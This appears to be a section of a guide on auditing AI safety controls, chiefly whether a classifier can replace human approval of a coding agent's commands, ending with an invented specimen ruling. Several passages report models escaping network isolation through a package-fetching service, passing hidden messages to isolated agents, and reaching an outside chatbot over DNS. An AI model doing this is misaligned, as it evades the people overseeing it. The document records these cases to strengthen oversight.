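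Companies can also cheat by changing what they submit for testing. Celotex, which made most of the insulation on Grenfell Tower, failed its first large fire test in February 2014. For the second, it added fire-resistant boards at critical points, including in front of the sensors whose readings would decide the result, and the wall passed. Celotex then marketed the insulation as acceptable for tall buildings without mentioning the boards. The drawings BRE held didn't show them, so anyone who compared the drawings with the rig would have noticed the boards.

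A dishonest company could make its classifier stricter whenever it recognised the auditor's account. To detect this, the auditor can compare results from the announced test with results from staged commands sent unannounced in ordinary sessions. If the classifier catches 95% of the commands in the announced test and 70% in ordinary sessions, the auditor should use the lower figure until someone explains the difference.

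### Who pays the auditor

These warning signs help only if the auditor wants to find them. The auditor may not want to, because the client usually pays for the audit and can hire someone else next time.

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, where the law required many plants to hire an auditor to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly chose some plants for a different system (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They assigned auditors to these plants at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy.

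Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the plants they audited polluted less. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the source of payment and how much from the repeat measurements. A customer who can't change who pays the auditor could still hire someone to recheck a sample of the auditor's work.

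AI certification has some of the same weaknesses. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser notes that a company seeking the certificate chooses its auditor and decides which agent, tools and data the audit covers. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to the companies it certifies. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that wanted good ratings paid for them.

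The company's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money if a certified agent causes harm. The incentive is real, but it applies only to harm that leads to a claim under their policies. If an agent leaks people's details and they never find out, the insurer may pay nothing.

Auditors can give in to pressure without being bribed or clearly deciding to be lenient. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found no evidence that the BRE employee who ran the Celotex tests had anything to gain personally. BRE had gradually grown closer to its clients and come to see its job as helping them solve their problems. In 2014, while doubts about K15 were growing, a manager at the organisation that issued the 2009 certificate was preparing a quotation to certify up to 30 other Kingspan products. That autumn, the organisation kept extending K15's certificate without having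 seen the test evidence. Rules like those for payment cards, which stop assessors from testing controls they helped design, would not have prevented either problem.

Auditors also depend on their clients for information. Kingspan did not disclose four failed tests of the newer version of K15 to the body that issued the first K15 certificate. An auditor of the coding agent should therefore ask for every test of the classifier, including abandoned ones, and get the results directly from any outside testers. A list of only successful tests is suspicious if the company has been developing the classifier for two years.

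Finally, the company that proposes a substitute usually keeps the savings while other people bear much of the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that replacing the approvers with the classifier saves the software company $400,000 a year but lets through 20 more dangerous commands a year, each of which costs the customer $50,000 on average. The customer would lose $1 million a year, but the company would still prefer the classifier unless the contract made it pay for the damage. An auditor can't change the contract, but can point out who gains and who loses, and give the people at risk a chance to respond.

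### When refusing is the worse mistake

Refusing every substitute, as an auditor who has read about these cases may want to do, also has drawbacks, but they attract less attention. People can trace a leak caused by a classifier to the auditor who approved it, but hardly anyone will blame an auditor for keeping tired approvers who let through commands that the classifier would have stopped.

US headlight rules show how long a strict requirement can keep out a better design. They required separate high and low beams, which ruled out adaptive headlights that dim only the part of the beam that would dazzle another driver. In 2013, when European drivers could already buy these headlights, Toyota asked the US regulator to allow them, but the regulator didn't do so until 2022.

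A strict rule can also become a formality that protects nobody. Before the Grenfell fire, NHBC's specialists knew that K15 was combustible and did not meet the guidance for insulation on tall buildings, but its inspectors kept accepting it. Judith Hackitt, who led the 2018 review, made a similar point when critics complained that she had not recommended a ban on combustible materials. According to Designing Buildings' *Hackitt review of the building regulations and fire safety, final report*, she replied that the guidance already required materials of limited combustibility or full tests. Human approval of an AI agent's commands can likewise become a formality that doesn't protect anyone.

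A simple calculation shows when each mistake costs more. Let *p* be the probability that the substitute is worse than the control in place, *H* the extra harm if the auditor accepts it and it is worse, and *B* the harm it would prevent if it is better. Accepting the substitute leads to less expected harm if

*p* × *H* < (1 − *p*) × *B*, which is the same as *p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*).

Suppose the company's tired approvers stop 30 of every 100 dangerous commands. The classifier will stop 75 if it works well and 20 if it works badly, so *B* is 45 and *H* is 10. Accepting it reduces expected harm if the chance that it works badly is below 82%. Now suppose the approvers are careful and stop 80, and the classifier will stop 85 if it works well and 50 if it works badly. *B* is then 5 and *H* is 30, so accepting it reduces expected harm only if the chance that it works badly is below 14%.

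The calculation is about harm, so in the first case it could justify an open exception but not a finding of equivalence. The figures also give every missed command equal weight, so the auditor should adjust *H* and *B* if some misses would do much more damage than others.

Wrongly accepting a substitute is usually the worse mistake if the existing control works, the harm is permanent, or the people at risk had no say. It is also worse if failures would stay hidden for years, as they did in New Zealand's walls, or if other companies will use the approval as a precedent. Wrongly refusing a substitute is usually worse if measurements show that the existing control does little and the company can limit the damage and return to the old control quickly when the substitute fails.

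## Writing the decision and keeping it under review

At the end of the audit of the coding agent's classifier, the auditor has a comparison on staged commands, some design documents, a few months of logs and perhaps a letter from the customer. This evidence doesn't combine into a single score, but the auditor still has to turn it into a ruling that someone else can check later.

### A safety case for the substitute

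Engineers in aviation and nuclear power handle mixed evidence with a safety case. They state a claim, break it into steps and attach evidence to each step. A good safety case also lists the doubts that would defeat each step, so readers can see whether the engineers have answered them.

Here is a short example of a written decision, for an invented deployment at the software company. An outside auditor had careful engineers and the classifier judge the same 1,000 dangerous commands, 800 from ordinary project work and 200 from work on systems that hold customer data. The claim is that the classifier protects at least as well as human approval in ordinary project work at this company.

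| Step in the argument | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval was there to prevent destructive commands and leaks, and to make someone answerable | A letter that the customer wrote before the test | The customer also wanted a person to decide on each command |
| Every risky command reaches the classifier | The agent's log, matched with a server log that the agent cannot write to | The agent can act by a route that skips the classifier |
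| The classifier stops about as many dangerous commands as careful engineers do | The test on 800 commands | The commands were too easy, or the classifier's developer had seen them |
| The staged commands resemble real ones | The auditor built them from the engineers' own requests | The engineers now use the agent for different work |
| The company's monitor still catches some of what the classifier misses | The monitor's results on those misses | Both use the same model and fail together |
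| A named manager answers for the classifier's decisions | The manager's written acceptance | The manager has no power to switch the classifier off |

The claim fails if any step fails. A perfect score in the third step does not help with commands that never reach the classifier, and adding up marks for each step could hide that gap. The auditor should also list doubts before reading the company's evidence, because a company arguing for its own substitute will mostly look for reasons it is right. The auditor should record any remaining doubt in the decision, usually as a limit on where the company may use the classifier.

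AI developers have begun to take up the idea. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". The company wants to have structured safety documents before it continues any reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) on its most advanced models, but it acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation will be hard.

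In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out how a model moves from research to use by staff and then to public release. Before each move, the model and its safeguards must both pass a safety review, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold release if the evidence falls short, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research, and more on the model's own behavior and on classifiers after release. Because the most important safeguards change between stages, an auditor should likewise rule on one deployment at a time. But OpenAI reviews its own models, checked by an internal advisory group and a board committee, so its reviews are not a template for an independent ruling.

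### When there is nothing to compare

Some substitutes can't be tested on the same cases as the original safeguard. For example, if a contract requires a person to approve every email that the agent sends outside the company, the company might instead remove the agent's email tool. The agent then can't send any dangerous emails to test. The claim that the substitute is equally effective has to rest on design evidence, such as configuration files, network rules and lists of permissions. If these show that the agent has no way to send data out, the auditor doesn't need a catch rate.

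It is hard to be sure that an agent has no way to reach outside systems. An agent without email may still be able to upload a file to a public code repository. In July 2026 OpenAI's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet during a cybersecurity evaluation. 日本時事新聞 reports that they went through an internal service for fetching software packages, and that they also used it to leave messages for agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. On 20 September an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. A diagram of either network would presumably have shown no connection to the internet.

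OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of its research systems. An auditor can ask for the same kind of attack on a capability that a company says it has removed.

Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a configuration can show what an agent could do, but only a record of a run shows what it did. Design evidence can therefore support a claim that an action is impossible, if the configuration is in force, and it can disprove a claim outright. It can't show how often a classifier or an engineer will judge a command correctly. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) add in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that the auditor needs the configuration loaded at run time, because a software package may silently load a reduced set of rules.

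A prescribed procedure can also lack a catch rate. Suppose a rule requires a manager to review the agent's permissions every Monday, and the company instead makes each permission expire at the end of the task. The auditor can compare how long unneeded permissions last under each safeguard. If permissions become unnecessary at random times, even a perfect weekly review leaves them in place for three and a half days on average. Automatic expiry leaves them only until the end of the task, which may be only an hour later. The auditor can therefore conclude without a test that automatic expiry is better at removing old permissions. But it doesn't give a manager the chance to notice that a permission was a bad idea in the first place. If the review was also meant to do that, the company has to offer another safeguard for that purpose.

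### Four possible rulings

| Ruling | When it applies | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | The evidence rules out a loss as large as the margin for all the work and threats that the rule covers, and something replaces each of the control's other purposes | The company may use the substitute everywhere |
| Equivalent within stated limits | The same is true, but only for some of the work, tools or threats | The company may use the substitute within the limits and must keep the prescribed control elsewhere |
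| Not shown | The evidence can't rule out a loss as large as the margin | The prescribed control stays, and the company may apply again |
| Worse | The evidence shows a loss larger than the margin, or nothing replaces one of the purposes | The prescribed control stays until the company changes the substitute |

In the invented test, the customer had accepted a margin of 3 percentage points. On the 800 commands from ordinary work, the engineers stopped 704 (88%) and the classifier stopped 712 (89%). These totals include 54 commands that only the engineers stopped and 62 that only the classifier stopped. The paired calculation from "Comparing two safeguards on the same cases" gives a 95% interval of −3.6 to 1.6 points for the classifier's extra misses. The classifier passes because the upper limit is below 3 points.

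On the 200 commands from systems with customer data, the engineers stopped 178 and the classifier stopped 170. They disagreed on 36. The interval for the difference runs from −1.9 to 9.9 points, so the classifier could be slightly better than the engineers on these commands or much worse. The ruling is "not shown" for that work and "equivalent within stated limits" for the application as a whole.

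Zhao uses three similar verdicts for claims about agents (supported, contradicted and undecidable) but leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when the records don't settle a claim. For equivalence claims, the rule often answers that question. Where the applicant must prove equivalence, as under Article 41(5) of the EU AI Act, "not shown" has to count as a refusal, because otherwise the applicant would gain by testing less.

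For example, a classifier might miss 20% of dangerous commands when the approvers miss 10%, with a margin of 5 points. If the company tests each safeguard on 40 commands, there is only about a 10% chance that the result will prove the classifier worse by more than the margin. If "not shown" let the company go ahead, this classifier would be approved about nine times out of ten, and the company's best strategy would be to run the smallest test allowed. Where a regulator has to disprove compliance instead, the regulator needs the larger test.

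A refusal of this kind does not mean the classifier is bad, and the auditor should state what evidence would settle the question. If the two safeguards are equally good on systems with customer data and keep disagreeing on 18% of commands, the company needs about 1,570 test commands for an 80% chance of passing. It may decide that keeping human approval for those systems is cheaper.

### What the record must fix

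Zhao points out that the claim "A person approves every external email" doesn't specify a policy, a period or any records. To make such a claim auditable, the parties must agree on four things before anyone reads the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and dates covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

For each equivalence decision, the auditor should record the agent's model version, tools and permissions, along with the classifier's version and setting. Otherwise, a decision about "the coding agent" would seem to cover a later version that can send email. The record should also list the threats that the test covered, those that nobody tested, the baseline, and the margin, with the reason for choosing it. It should include the data and the name of whoever produced each part, so that readers can tell which results came from the company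 seeking approval.

Zhao's worked example shows why it matters who writes a record. A firm requires a person to use a separate server to approve each email that has an attachment. For one email, the agent's own chat window records that an employee clicked to confirm, but the server's complete log contains no approval. That one email disproves the claim that every email met the policy. Elsewhere in the example, the agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments, while the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The signature can show that nobody altered the log's entries, but not that the log is complete.

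Zhao proves more generally that if the company and its agent can leave actions out of their own records, no reliable method can establish from those records alone that every action complied. The proof depends on a simple model in which, for instance, outside record-keepers are always accurate. The emails are invented, and Zhao has not tested the method in real audits. A 2026 preprint by Dai and colleagues, which Zhao cites, provides some experimental support. A tamper-evident log kept by an agent's own software revealed none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, whereas a log kept outside that software revealed all 28.

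Most of an equivalence claim concerns rates, so one missed command doesn't disprove it. But "every risky command reaches the classifier" is a claim of Zhao's type, and a single risky command that bypassed the classifier disproves it. The auditor needs a second log to check for such commands.

### How independent the audit was

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading an auditor's independence from 0 to 3 on each of three questions: who controls and pays the auditor, how many technical components the auditor's AI tools share with the system under audit, and who could have altered the evidence. The lowest grade becomes the overall grade. An auditor appointed by a regulator would still get 0 for using the audited company's own model to check logs that the agent wrote about itself.

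They calculate from assumed values that an ordinary internal audit of an agent might report only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. They assume that the audit team uses a second agent from the same model family and that 90% of this agent's misses share a cause with the first agent's. The second agent then catches only about 9.9% of what the first one missed. They also assume that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds, which reduces the figure to 5.9% (0.6 × 9.9%). Different assumptions would give a very different figure.

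The concern about shared components has better support. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families carried about as much information as two independent ones. An auditor who has nine models label the test commands should therefore not treat their agreement as nine independent opinions, and should have people label at least a sample of the commands.

Using the lowest grade as the overall grade is easier to dispute, because a 2 for payment and a 2 for evidence don't measure the same thing. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that redrawing the levels on one scale could change an audit's overall grade even if the audit itself stayed the same. The auditor can avoid most of this problem by reporting all three grades.

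They also want each important record to show whether the observation was complete, what it was drawn from and what it left out. This is sensible because an authentic record can still mislead. If a log stores only the first part of each script, even a signed log won't show what the rest of the script did.

Some developers are letting outside organizations assess their safeguards. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, under rules on conflicts of interest, cool-off periods and disputes. It is too early to know how well those rules work.

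### Retests and an end date

An approval loses value as the agent and its surroundings change. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) rates audits of a model's behaviour as the quickest to go out of date and audits of governance as the slowest. This rating comes from analysis, not an experiment, but it fits the coding agent. The classifier's test score may be out of date after one software update, while the manager responsible for the classifier may stay in the job for years. The paper also cites a gap of roughly 110 days between major model releases, so a yearly audit could miss two or three new models.

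The right retest depends on what has changed. If the company updates the classifier, the auditor can rerun the old commands and add new ones. If it replaces the model behind the agent, rerunning the old commands achieves little, because the unchanged classifier will judge them much as before. The new model may propose different dangerous commands, so the auditor has to collect some. If the company adds a tool, the auditor needs test commands that use it. Wider permissions can make a harmless command dangerous, so someone has to relabel the old commands.

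OpenAI has demonstrated a low-effort first check for a changed safeguard. It replayed a small set of past situations in which a model had pursued misaligned actions, this time with a new monitoring system. The new system caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged all those it missed to be low-severity. Such a replay can show that a new version is worse, but it can't replace testing on held-out cases.

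The approval also needs an expiry date, because a company may not notice that its engineers have started using the agent for different work. The EU Code of Practice generally requires signatories to update the Model Reports on their most capable models at least every six months. Six months seems a reasonable limit for a classifier's approval too, with the classifier measured against the original baseline at each renewal.

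### Planted cases and the way back

Between retests, the auditor can plant staged dangerous commands among the agent's ordinary ones. Airport security services similarly add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Someone outside the classifier's team writes the commands. If the classifier allows one, a separate program stops it before it runs.

Suppose the classifier's true catch rate is 89% and the auditor plants 400 different commands a month. One standard error of the monthly result is

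√(0.89 × 0.11 / 400) ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points.

A monthly result of 84% would be 5 points low, or about three standard errors. Chance alone would produce a fall that large in well under one month in a hundred. With only 100 planted commands a month, the standard error would be 3.1 points, and the same fall could easily be due to chance.

The auditor has to choose the alarm level in advance. If the alarm goes off only at three standard errors (337 or fewer of the 400 stopped), the chance of detecting a drop in the classifier's true rate to 84% in the first month is only slightly better than even. An alarm at two standard errors (343 or fewer) raises that chance to about 85%, but a classifier whose rate hasn't dropped would then have roughly a one-in-four chance of setting off a false alarm during a year. A reasonable compromise is to order a retest at 343 or fewer and return to human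 approval at 337 or fewer.

Detecting a slow decline requires totalling results over a longer period. A drop of 2 points is hard to see in one month, but over four months it amounts to about two and a half standard errors.

Planted cases measure protection only against the kinds of danger somebody thought to plant. The decision should therefore include other triggers for returning to the prescribed control, such as serious harm or the discovery that commands have been bypassing the classifier.

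A trigger is useful only if the company can act on it. When OpenAI's agent reached the outside chatbot in September, monitoring detected it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the work took two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞. OpenAI has since built a central control that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and output also stops if the control fails. The software company needs the same default on a smaller scale, so that commands wait for a person if the classifier crashes. The company should also have its engineers approve commands by hand for a day every few months, because people who have not done it for a year will probably do it badly.

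### A specimen decision

The companies, people and figures in this decision are invented.

**Decision on a substitute for human approval, 1 December 2026**

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Parties | Larkfield Software (applicant), Orrin Insurance (customer), Dunmore Audit (auditor, paid by Larkfield) |
| Prescribed control | Clause 14: an engineer approves each risky command before the coding agent runs it |
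| Substitute | Classifier version 3.1, standard setting |
| **Ruling** | **Equivalent within stated limits, for ordinary project work. Not shown for systems that hold customer data, where human approval stays.** |
| Purposes of the control | To prevent destructive commands and data leaks, and to keep a named person answerable (Orrin's letter of 1 October 2026) |
| Agent | Model A, version 2.3, with a command line and a file editor |
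| Permissions | Larkfield's own project repositories. No email or web access |
| Threats covered | Honest mistakes, and actions beyond what the user authorised |
| Threats not covered | Instructions planted by outsiders, a model with aims of its own, deliberate misuse by an engineer |
| Baseline | Careful approval by 12 experienced engineers, each reading 60 commands a day. One command in 20 was dangerous |
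| Margin | 3 percentage points, or about 6 extra missed commands a year. Orrin agreed to this before the test |
| Result, ordinary work | Engineers stopped 704 of 800 and the classifier 712. Extra misses: −3.6 to 1.6 points |
| Result, customer data | Engineers stopped 178 of 200 and the classifier 170. Extra misses: −1.9 to 9.9 points |
| False alarms | The classifier blocked 95 of 19,000 harmless commands (0.5%) |
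| Who produced the data | Dunmore wrote the commands, and its staff labelled them by hand. Larkfield supplied the agent's log and the separate server log |
| Independence (0 to 3) | Control of the auditor 2, shared components 3, evidence 2. Larkfield signs its logs and sends Orrin a daily fingerprint that would expose later changes |
| Conditions | The head of engineering answers for the classifier's decisions and can switch it off. An engineer approves each new outside software package |
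| Monitoring | Dunmore plants 400 commands a month and retests if the classifier stops 343 or fewer |
| Return to human approval | At once if the classifier stops 337 or fewer in a month, if an allowed command causes serious harm, or if any risky command bypasses the classifier |
| Retest before use | Any change to the model, its tools, its permissions or the classifier |
| Expiry | 31 May 2027 |

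**Reasons.** For ordinary work, the test rules out a loss of protection as large as the margin. Dangerous commands were more common in the test than they are at Larkfield, which probably made the engineers more alert and harder for the classifier to match. Dunmore matched the two logs for October and found no risky command that had bypassed the classifier. For systems that hold customer data, 200 commands were too few to rule out a serious loss of protection. Larkfield may apply again with a test of about 1,570 commands. Nobody has tested the classifier against planted instructions, so the agent must stay off the web and an engineer must approve outside packages.

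Signed: M. Okafor, Dunmore Audit, who had authority to refuse.
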